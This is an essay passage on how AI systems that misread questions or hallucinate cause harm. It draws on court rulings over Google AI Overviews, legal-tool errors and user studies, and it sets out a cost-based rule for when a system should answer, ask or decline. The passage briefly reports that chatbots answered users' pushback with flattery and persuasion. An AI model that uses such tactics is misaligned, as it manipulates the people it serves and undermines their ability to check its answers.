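Suppose two people ask a system about Newport, a name that many towns share. One asks which day the council collects the bins, and the other asks the time of high tide before a walk along the shore. The system picks the wrong Newport for both and gives equally plausible answers, "Tuesday" and "4.10 pm". The first person puts the bins out on the wrong day, but the second could get cut off by the water.

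As with the question about the tide, an answer to a health question can be dangerous without containing anything false. Many overviews of baby care leave out basic medical safeguards, so a parent who reads one may get accurate advice and still not learn when to call a doctor.

In September 2025, the Frankfurt Regional Court refused to grant plastic surgeons an injunction over an AI Overview about penis enlargement, according to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit*. The court refused because the text was "ultimately not false" when read in its complete context. That is a fair way to judge accuracy, but it is less useful for judging the risk to patients, because someone who stops after the first few lines misses that context.

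The surgeons' case was largely about competition. The judges accepted that overviews can take visitors away from other websites, and they thought an objectively wrong overview might be unlawful for that reason. They didn't need to find that any patient had come to harm.

### Near misses

Readers tend to catch the irrelevant answers that would have done the least damage. Someone who asks for a definition and gets "Message ignored!" discards it because it is plainly not a definition. A near miss is harder to catch because it has the right form and roughly the right subject, and the only wrong detail is one the reader asked about because they didn't know it. When the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked Copilot who had won the 2025 election, it got an answer about 2024. The answer presumably named real parties and a real winner, so a reader abroad would have had little reason to doubt it.

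Legal research can easily produce near misses because so many rules and cases resemble one another. *Hallucination-Free* (Magesh, 2025) gives examples of errors by AI tools made for lawyers. Lexis+ AI relied on the "undue burden" test from *Casey*, an abortion case that the US Supreme Court overruled in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. The answer would have been right before *Dobbs*, but practically every American lawyer has heard of that decision and would notice the error. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research made up a statement and attributed it to the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure. Far fewer lawyers could say from memory whether a sentence belongs in those rules.

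The study counts a response as hallucinated if it contains a false statement or wrongly claims that a source supports a statement. It counts a response as "incomplete" if it refuses to answer, makes factual claims without citations, or is accurate but doesn't address the question. This separates irrelevance from falsehood, but it also groups refusals, the safest kind of failure, with accurate answers to the wrong question. Those answers are much riskier because a lawyer may not notice that the tool has answered a slightly different question, whereas a refusal is obvious.

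Invented cases look real but are easy to expose. thecriticalpost, in *AI*, describes an April 2025 order by a magistrate judge in New York who found that a lawyer's motion relied on five nonexistent cases. Courts around the world flagged hundreds of filings with invented citations that year. The citations had plausible case numbers, and some carried the initials of real judges. *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points to lawyers in New York and Texas who had already got into serious trouble over fictitious cases in 2023 and 2024.

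A court is an unusually good place to catch this kind of error because the opposing lawyer has every reason to look up the citations, and the judge can look them up too. The hundreds of filings show that many lawyers didn't check their citations and that someone else did. The lawyer may have to pay a fine, and the client loses the support for their argument.

A real case about a different legal point would be harder to catch than an invented one, because it is in the database under the right number and someone has to read it to find out that it isn't relevant.

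### An experiment on noticing errors

Nahar and colleagues tested how well people recognise errors in AI answers, and whether search results help. They chose 54 general questions, such as what happens if you swallow gum. For each question, they used three language models (GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1) to write an accurate answer and two false ones. The accurate answer to the gum question is that gum generally passes through the digestive system. The answer with a "minor hallucination" starts the same way but adds that gum can often block the intestines and require medical attention. In the answer with a "major hallucination", the gum wraps around the internal organs and causes uncontrollable laughter. The researchers checked by hand that the false answers were false, and used two models to confirm that they didn't agree with the accurate one.

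The analysis covers 560 US adults, randomly assigned to three groups. A control group of 191 people saw only the questions and answers. A second group of 192 also saw the top three Google results for each question. The remaining 177 had to search for themselves, starting from a search box that already contained a query, and upload a screenshot of what they found. Each person saw nine questions, three of each kind, each with one answer. They rated the answer's accuracy from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), and how confident they were in that rating.

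The table shows the average accuracy ratings.

| Type of answer | No search results | Results supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor hallucination | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Major hallucination | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Without search results, people rated answers with minor hallucinations only 0.32 points below accurate ones. Search results helped, about doubling the gap to 0.62 points when the researchers supplied them and 0.74 when people searched for themselves. But answers with minor hallucinations still averaged more than 3, the middle of the scale, in both search groups, even though about nine in ten sets of results contained a correct answer.

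On average, the control group gave a mid-scale rating even to the category that includes the story about gum and laughter. Some errors that look absurd on the page evidently seem less absurd to people who come across them without a warning.

In all three groups, people were least confident about their ratings of minor hallucinations, so they had some sense that these were hard to judge. People who enjoy analytical thinking gave major hallucinations lower ratings than others did, but they were no better at spotting minor ones. They were also more confident in their ratings of every kind of answer.

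The experiment tested false answers to questions that the models had understood, so it is only indirect evidence about misread questions. Readers are probably also less likely to notice a near miss than a plainly irrelevant answer. Searching might help less with near misses, because someone who types the same ambiguous question into a search engine may get results about the same wrong Newport, which would seem to confirm the answer. Nahar and colleagues mention earlier research in which searching the web sometimes led people to worse decisions than not searching, because the results were inaccurate or biased. They suggest testing irrelevant and inaccurate search results next.

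They also found that people who could check the AI's answers more easily thought less of it, which might make companies hesitate to make checking easier. The groups with search results rated the AI an average of 3.34 and 3.33 out of 5 for qualities such as competence and reliability, compared with 3.55 in the control group. The researchers suggest that the extra work may also have annoyed participants, who had no personal interest in the answers.

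### Who opens the links?

Two of the three groups were given search results or had to look for some. Ordinary users can read the answer and move on. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that people are less likely to click on links in Google when an AI summary appears. This doesn't prove that they believe the summary, since some may have only wanted a rough idea. But people who don't open the link can't see that the article is about a different doctor.

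Some people may not realise that they are reading an AI's answer. *New sources of inaccuracy?* cites a survey in which 99% of Americans had used a product with AI features, but only 64% recognised that they had. People who don't recognise an AI overview would have no particular reason to treat it more cautiously than a dictionary box.

Knowing about AI isn't a reliable defence either. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) argues that the way these products work encourages people to assume that a polished answer is correct, and that AI experts also fall for false ones. Its example is a published work in which the New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotations. Opening a source is a better check than arguing with the chatbot, since Axios reports that the more people pushed back on answers they thought were wrong, the more the AI used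 persuasion techniques such as flattery.

### The oil company with 850 employees

ProPublica's *How Google And AI Nearly Made A Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (2026) describes what thorough checking can involve. Reporter Justin Elliott and his colleagues had spent weeks investigating a Texas businessman who seemed to be struggling to raise money for an oil refinery. Shortly before publication, they looked at the website of another company he had set up. According to the site, the company had more than 850 employees and could store 28 million barrels of oil at six hubs around the world. Elliott felt "a brief flash of panic" that they had missed a major business.

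Google's AI Overview described the company as the website did. When Elliott searched for an award the company claimed to have won, the overview listed the company among the recent winners and praised its "rapid expansion".

The reporters couldn't find any trace of several of the company's executives. Its Texas phone numbers were also listed online for a baklava caterer, a taxi service and an obstetrician's office, and nobody answered any of them. The numbers for the Netherlands, Singapore and China were dead. The site's code contained a note inviting its maker to request a missing feature "in your next prompt". Someone had registered the web address that year through a business that sells an AI website builder for $2.99 a month. The company is legally registered, but everything on its website appears to be fictional.

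The overview addressed the question and repeated what was on the web, as it had with the advice to eat rocks. The two errors differ in what a reader needs to know to catch them. Anyone can reject a diet of rocks, but an oil storage company with 850 employees sounds plausible. Elliott became suspicious because the website contradicted weeks of his own research, and he had the time and skill to investigate. A job applicant or a small investor would have found a professional website and a Google answer that agreed with it, and might have counted them as two sources.

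If ProPublica had believed the overview, it could have passed the error on to all its readers, who would have had even less reason to check it because it came from a respected news organisation.

### Harm to people who never searched

A user who gets a bad answer at least has the chance to doubt it, but the two companies in a Munich case had no such chance because it was their customers who read the false answers.

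The companies publish books and magazines. In January 2026, someone searched for the name of their online shop and "Betrugsmasche" (German for "scam"), and got an AI Overview that began "Yes". It stated that the business was known for dubious practices, lured customers into subscription traps and kept changing its name to avoid being traced. It also advised readers not to pay unjustified demands and to consider hiring a lawyer. A customer with an ordinary bill could easily have taken this as a reason not to pay.

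According to the Munich Regional Court's judgment of 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026), the error arose because the overview combined the publishers with other, unrelated businesses. None of the linked pages made that connection, and the first source the overview cited, a law firm's warning about one of those businesses, didn't mention the publishers.

The search term affected how many people might see this, because Google's autocomplete suggested "Betrugsmasche" to people who typed the shop's name. Someone who only wanted to order a magazine could follow that suggestion, which falsely implied a scam, and end up reading about one in an answer from another Google feature.

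A false answer can be expensive even if few people read it. techhelp.ca's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* describes a lawsuit by Wolf River, a Minnesota business that an AI Overview wrongly linked to the state attorney general's case against solar-finance companies. Wolf River says it lost several contracts as a result, including one worth $150,000 with a customer who read the claim and pulled out. It is seeking between $110 million and $210 million. In Ontario, the musician Ashley MacIsaac is suing over an overview that he claims confused him with a man of the same surname and described him as a convicted sex offender. Neither has proved these allegations in court.

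### Can readers be expected to check?

Google argued before LG München I that sensible users know they can't trust AI-generated information blindly and can use the links to check it. The court accepted that users may be able to check an overview, but held that Google is still responsible for what it contains. The judges compared the overview to a newspaper headline. A publisher can be liable for a headline that makes a complete statement, even if the article inside corrects the impression, because many people read only the front page.

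They wrote that the overview contained a complete statement and no hint that it might be unreliable, so users would normally have no reason to look further. They also found Google's argument weak, because the feature would be much less useful than Google said if everyone had to check every link.

The court's view of readers fits the experiment fairly well. People in the control group rated slightly wrong answers almost as highly as accurate ones, even though they had been specifically asked to judge accuracy. Google's argument would be stronger for irrelevant answers, because readers can see without a link that "Message received!" doesn't define "disregard".

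Google is appealing the ruling. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the case concerns "specific and narrow errors" rather than the basic way in which overviews present web content. Google has also said that the overwhelming majority of its overviews are accurate. Both statements could be true and make little difference to the publishers, because a low average error rate does not protect the people the remaining errors are about.

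### Taking an answer back

Everyone who opens a newspaper article after it has been corrected will see the correction, but an AI Overview can differ from one search to the next. The publishers' evidence included two texts from searches six days apart, with overlapping but different accusations. Their lawyers complained to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form. A search on 10 February still produced much the same claims. On 24 February, Google asked for more information.

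Later overviews were correct and even told readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business. But the law firm SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) explains that the court didn't think switching off one answer was enough, because the system might generate something similar at any time. The court therefore prohibited the claims themselves, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

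No court can make the correction reach everyone who read the earlier versions. A customer who decided against ordering a magazine won't search again to see whether the answer has changed. A financial loss is much easier to make up for when it's known who lost the money. In another case that Nahar and colleagues mention, Air Canada was liable after its chatbot gave passengers inaccurate guidance. A payment can repair much of that kind of harm, and the airline knows whom to pay.

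### Who pays for the error?

When an overview repeats a false claim from a website, the victim can at least try to sue the website. The Munich publishers couldn't do that, because no website had made the claims. The judges thought that shielding Google in such cases would leave the victim with nobody to hold responsible. They reasoned that Google chose to offer the overviews, controls the algorithms behind them, and can compare an overview with its sources without contacting anyone.

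Four days later, a Berlin court ruled for Google in a trademark case about perfumes. AI-generated texts had named cheaper "scent twins" of a company's branded perfumes and linked to the shops that sold them, and the company argued that Google was misusing its trademarks. According to SKW Schwarz, the court found that the texts largely reflected the ordinary search results and included a link for each statement. It also found that a reasonably observant user would see the texts as a way of presenting search results, not as Google advertising perfume.

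The rulings apply different areas of law, so the Berlin decision doesn't show that Google can safely repeat false claims if it links to them. Still, both courts asked roughly what researchers ask about faithfulness, which is whether the text goes beyond its sources. SKW Schwarz warns that even an overview with no invented content could count as Google's own statement if it evaluates the sources and gives advice.

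Such rulings mean that companies can lose money over errors that previously harmed only other people. In a passage quoted by Techdirt, security expert Bruce Schneier argues that this could make many uses of AI agents unprofitable, including AI lawyers and doctors. Techdirt adds that Google could remove overviews in Germany if a higher court upholds the Munich ruling, whereas a chatbot company has little to sell without its AI-written answers.

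Agents also take away the user's chance to notice an error before it has consequences. Someone who searches for flights to Paris and gets a list of flights to Berlin will see the mistake and search again. An agent that makes the same mistake and has permission to pay could buy the ticket before anyone checks. The user might then be able to cancel it with a few clicks or might lose the full fare, depending on the airline's refund policy.

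## When should a system answer, ask or decline?

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that how sure scientists need to be depends on how bad it would be if they were wrong. His paper, "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments", compares the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. A sensible person wants much stronger evidence about the drug. Evidence never completely proves either hypothesis, so whoever accepts one has to decide when the evidence is good enough, and that depends partly on how serious a mistake would be. Philosophers call the risk of such a mistake "inductive risk".

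Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses, because they can report a probability and let other people decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this objection, arguing that a statement such as "the probability is 80%" is itself a claim that someone has to accept on limited evidence.

Heather Douglas's "Inductive Risk and Values in Science" (2000) extended Rudner's argument to choices scientists make before they reach a conclusion. In research on whether dioxins cause cancer, pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. A pathologist who counts the borderline slides as tumours will raise more false alarms, and one who doesn't will miss more cancers. A system makes a similar early choice when it picks a reading of a question. Once it has searched for the football tournament, it can't answer the handball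 fan's question, however carefully it uses the results.

### A rule with four numbers

Rudner's argument can be turned into a rule. Let p be the chance that the system has read the question as the person meant it, b the benefit of a right answer, c the cost of a wrong one and k the cost of asking what the person meant. Assume for now that the answer is right whenever the reading is, and that the person always replies to a question and settles the matter. The average values are:

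answer = pb − (1 − p)c

ask = b − k

decline = 0

Answering therefore beats declining when

p > c/(b + c)

and asking beats answering when

(1 − p)(b + c) > k

In the second condition, 1 − p is the chance of a misreading, and b + c is the total loss from a misreading, since the person misses the benefit and suffers the harm.

The table applies the rule to a trivia question and a question about a dose of medicine. In both cases p is 0.8, b is 1 and k is 0.3, and only the harm from a wrong answer differs. All the numbers are made up.

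| | Trivia (c = 0.2) | Medicine dose (c = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of answering | 0.76 | −3.2 |
| Value of asking | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Value of declining | 0 | 0 |
| Answer rather than decline if p is above | 17% | 95% |
| Answer rather than ask if p is above | 75% | 98.6% |
| Best choice at p = 80% | Answer | Ask |

If nobody is there to reply, for instance because the system is writing a report overnight, it should still answer the trivia question but decline to give the dose.

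Under these assumptions, declining is the best choice only if the penalty for asking a question exceeds the value of a right answer. But a real system may also lack the knowledge to answer, and clarifying the question doesn't fix that. Suppose the system has only a 90% chance of getting the dose right even when the person's meaning is clear. Asking first is then worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 20 − 0.3 = −1.4, so declining is better.

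Declining can also do harm, because someone who gets no answer about a dose may guess. If that harm is d, the system should answer rather than decline when p is above (c − d)/(b + c). With d = 5, the threshold for the dose question falls from 95% to 71%. At p = 80%, answering would then be better than declining, though asking a clarifying question would still be much better than either.

The general approach dates back to at least 2000. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) credit Paek and Horvitz (2000) with treating clarification as a decision under uncertainty. Under this approach, a system assigns a probability to each thing the user might intend and compares the expected value of acting with that of asking.

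### Chow's rule and confidence targets

In 1957, the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that reads printed characters should answer and when it should decline. A machine that couldn't tell whether a mark was a 3 or an 8 could reject it and leave it for a person. Under Chow's rule, the machine names the most probable character if its probability is above a threshold, and otherwise rejects the mark. The threshold depends on the values assigned to an error, a rejection and a correct reading. With the values used here, it is c/(b + c).

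A higher threshold means fewer errors but more rejections. Chow's rule gives the fewest possible errors for any given rejection rate if the machine's probabilities are accurate.

Kalai and colleagues propose something similar for tests of language models, but they choose the threshold first and set the penalty to match. The model would be instructed to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. Putting b = 1 and c = t/(1 − t) into the first condition gives a threshold of t. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50% and 9 for a threshold of 90%. For 75%, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make guessing worthwhile above about 67%. The medicine question corresponds to a threshold of about 95%, and ordinary right-or-wrong grading to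 a threshold of zero.

Some exams for people deduct points for wrong answers, including India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and, in the past, the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues think the ideal penalty would reflect an error's real-world harm, but they consider this impractical because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the user. They would rather state a somewhat arbitrary confidence target in the instructions. A single model could then be the best at every target, whereas a hidden penalty favours whichever model happens to be about as cautious as the test's designers wanted.

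Evaluators can also check whether a model adjusts its behaviour to a stated target. If it answers just as many questions at a target of 90% as at 50%, it is not following the instruction.

The proposed instruction sets no score for a clarifying question. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the categories "correct", "incorrect" and "I don't know" are incomplete, and mention that a model can also signal uncertainty by asking questions.

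### Training models to ask

Language models still rarely ask clarifying questions, according to *Let Me Clarify* (2026). Part of the reason may be that developers often train models on comparisons of single replies, where a guess looks like a complete answer and the benefit of a question doesn't show yet. To address this, one method described in the paper simulates the rest of the conversation with artificial users and scores each clarifying question by the accuracy of the final answer.

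Khebour and Krishnaswamy tested the decision to ask in a setting where they could calculate the value of asking exactly. They used shopping dialogues in which a customer might ask "What size is that jacket?" in a room full of jackets. The model could name an item or ask about a feature such as brand, price or position, with a limit of three questions. It gained 1 point for the right item and lost 1 for a wrong one and 0.1 for each question.

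With these scores, a model that can find out what the user means with one question should ask whenever it is less than 95% sure. If the user is equally likely to mean either of two jackets, guessing scores zero on average, while asking and then answering correctly scores 0.9.

The researchers cite earlier studies in which language models tended to pick one of the possible items without asking. They used a seven-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen to compare ways of training a model to ask at the right time.

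Khebour and Krishnaswamy separated the decision to ask from the writing of the question. At each turn, one model wrote both a possible question and a possible answer, and a small added component, the "chooser", picked one. They trained only the chooser with rewards. This system asked the best number of questions more consistently than systems trained with two established methods.

They also explain why copying an ideal assistant isn't enough. A model trained by imitation learns what the ideal assistant would do, but its training penalizes asking a needless question and giving a wrong answer equally. It would behave the same whether the penalty for asking a question was 0.1 points or 0.9.

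The shop setting is very simplified, though, because the model gets a list of the items the customer might mean and the simulated customer always answers truthfully. In 23% of the ambiguous training cases, the original dialogue never made clear which item the customer wanted, so the researchers picked one at random.

### The cost of needless questions

In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained a Qwen model of the same size on questions with missing details. In one example, someone asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward" without giving a year, but the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. Their method, CIGAsk, uses two rewards in addition to a score for the final answer.

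The first measures how useful a clarifying question was:

gain = log P(right answer | conversation with the user's reply) − log P(right answer | conversation without it)

A copy of the model that doesn't change during training supplies these probabilities. A vague clarifying question gets little credit because the reply barely changes the probability of the right answer. The second reward adds 0.3 if the model asks about an ambiguous query, and subtracts 0.3 if it doesn't ask about one or if it asks about a clear query.

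The table shows results on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how much the words in the final answer overlap with those in the correct one.

| Method | Score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Always ask first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt the model to choose | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
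| Train on example conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |

Always asking a clarifying question worked worse than never asking, because the questions were often too vague to recover the missing detail and asking also made answers to clear queries worse. When the untrained model could decide whether to ask, it asked more often about clear queries than about ambiguous ones. Training it on example conversations that included clarifying questions improved its answers, but the trained model didn't ask any.

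Much of the improvement from 0.312 to 0.795 therefore came from ordinary training rather than asking. The benefit of asking is clearer on another dataset, AmbigNQ, where 79% of the questions are ambiguous. Exact matches with a correct answer rose from 5.8% to 10.9% after ordinary training and to 51.1% with CIGAsk.

Only about 16% of PACIFIC's questions are ambiguous, so most of CIGAsk's clarifying questions were unnecessary. In 1,000 queries, it would ask about 140 useful questions and 218 needless ones. Whether this is better than always answering depends on the stakes. Suppose each ambiguous query has two equally likely readings and each useful question settles which one is right. Under the trivia scoring, the useful questions would gain about 42 points, but the needless ones would lose about 65. Under the medicine scoring, the useful questions would gain more than 1,400 points, and the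 needless ones would still lose about 65.

CIGAsk's bonus is 0.3 however much harm a wrong answer would do. Li, Wu and Meng compare CIGAsk with SGP, a method with an adjustable penalty for asking a question. Such a setting could help a developer use one model for both a quiz app and a pharmacy.

The users were also simulated. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user and was told exactly what that user was supposed to want. Real people sometimes ignore a clarifying question, misunderstand it or leave, so asking has more drawbacks and the replies are less useful.

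But a good question can save time. *SpeakRL* (2025) reports that training a model on when and what to ask improved its success at tasks and shortened the conversations. Asking early can take less effort than correcting finished work, so k may be quite small for long tasks.

### Stating the reading or answering several

A system can also state its reading of the question in its answer. "For the US state of Georgia, it's Atlanta" takes a second longer to read than "Atlanta", but it lets a traveller who meant the country see the mistake.

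Let n be the chance that someone notices a stated misreading, and suppose that correcting it costs the same as answering a question. The value of this approach is

pb + (1 − p)[n(b − k) − (1 − n)c]

If everyone notices when the system states a wrong reading of their question, the value of stating the reading is 0.94 in both the trivia and medicine examples. This is better than asking every time (0.7) because only the people whose question the system misread have to do anything. For trivia, stating the reading is better than asking even if nobody notices the mistakes, because answering without stating it is already better than asking. For the dose, stating the reading is better than asking only if at least 94% of people would notice a mistake, which is a lot to expect from someone who is worried or in a hurry. A system could reasonably state its reading of a trivia question and continue, but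 wait for confirmation before giving a dose.

A system can also answer several readings of a question at once. Li, Wu and Meng describe research on this approach as treating ambiguity "from the answer side rather than the question side". The person doesn't have to clarify the question, and the approach works well when there are only a few readings with short answers, as in a medicine leaflet that lists doses by age. It would work badly for a question about tide times in Newport, because many towns have that name.

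### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. An early version, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, included "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among its default behaviours. The instruction doesn't specify when a question is necessary, which is the difficult part.

OpenAI revised the document in October 2026. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models increasingly need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how earlier conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what someone wants. If the traveller had mentioned Tbilisi the day before, the model could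 use that to raise p without asking a question.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, under the new version of the spec, a model should cover all the possible meanings of an ambiguous question if it can, and ask for clarification as needed. The model should also check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection, but the spec warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

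*Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, is Anthropic's equivalent for its Claude models. It says that Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation of a request, reading it "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed.

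The constitution tells Claude to ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity". It also treats asking unnecessary questions on simple tasks as a fault, and says that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. This means k and d in the rule are both above zero.

Neither company gives a number for how much doubt is too much, which is understandable because the right threshold is 75% for one question in the table and 98.6% for the other. But without a number, two models could behave quite differently and both appear to follow the guidance. The documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and Anthropic says Claude may not always behave that way.

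Google's AI Overviews now ask what the user meant in at least one situation. The typo notice Schwartz got in October 2026 included the line, "If you meant to type something else, please let me know". Asking is clearly the right choice for random letters, because no reading is likely, an answer would almost certainly be useless, and the person can retype the query in a few seconds. Schwartz says Google often shows an overview when it can't match a query to any web pages, and he thinks it would sometimes be better to say that it doesn't know.

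Such a notice is less likely to help when a typo produces another real word, as in "how to survive in the dessert", which is odd but readable. "Disregard" was harder still, because it contained no typo and the system had found a reading that seemed to fit.

### When the estimate of p is wrong

The calculation depends on p, and a system that has misread a question often has no sign that p is low. Wu and Xiao found that, for familiar words with special definitions, a model's stated confidence and repeated answers flagged errors about as well as chance. Chow's rule has the same weakness because it is optimal only if the probabilities are accurate.

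Suppose a system estimates p at 99% when the true figure is 60%. It will answer both questions in the table without asking. For trivia, this is a small mistake, because answering is worth 0.52 on average and asking would have been worth 0.7. The mistake is much larger for the dose, where answering is worth −7.4 on average.

Better tests of confidence would solve only part of the problem. The confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues propose can show whether a model can detect when it lacks a fact. Testing whether it can detect when it has misread someone would also require a record of what each person meant. Kalai and colleagues suggest extending their theory to such "hidden context", but their proposed tests don't include it.

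For high-stakes questions, a developer can avoid relying on p. The rule allows only a 1.4% chance of misreading the question about the dose, and hardly any system could show it was that sure of a stranger's meaning. It is simpler to have the system confirm the drug and the patient's age every time. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgment to fixed rules, but they too think rules make most sense when errors are severe enough. For low-stakes questions, a bad estimate of p does little damage, so the system can usually answer without asking.

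Stating the reading can also help when the system has a poor estimate of p, its chance of having understood the question, because the person knows what they meant. A system could do this by default, without first detecting that a question is ambiguous. But doing so for every question would be tedious, and it would fail whenever the person didn't notice that the reading was wrong.

The system may also misjudge the stakes, because they depend on what the question means. Suppose someone asks, "How much chocolate can Max have?" A wrong answer might give Max a stomach ache if he is a child, but chocolate can poison him if he is a dog. A system that assumes Max is a child will treat the question as harmless, so neither its p nor its c will give it a reason to ask. If it began its answer with "For a child", the dog's owner would have a chance to correct it.
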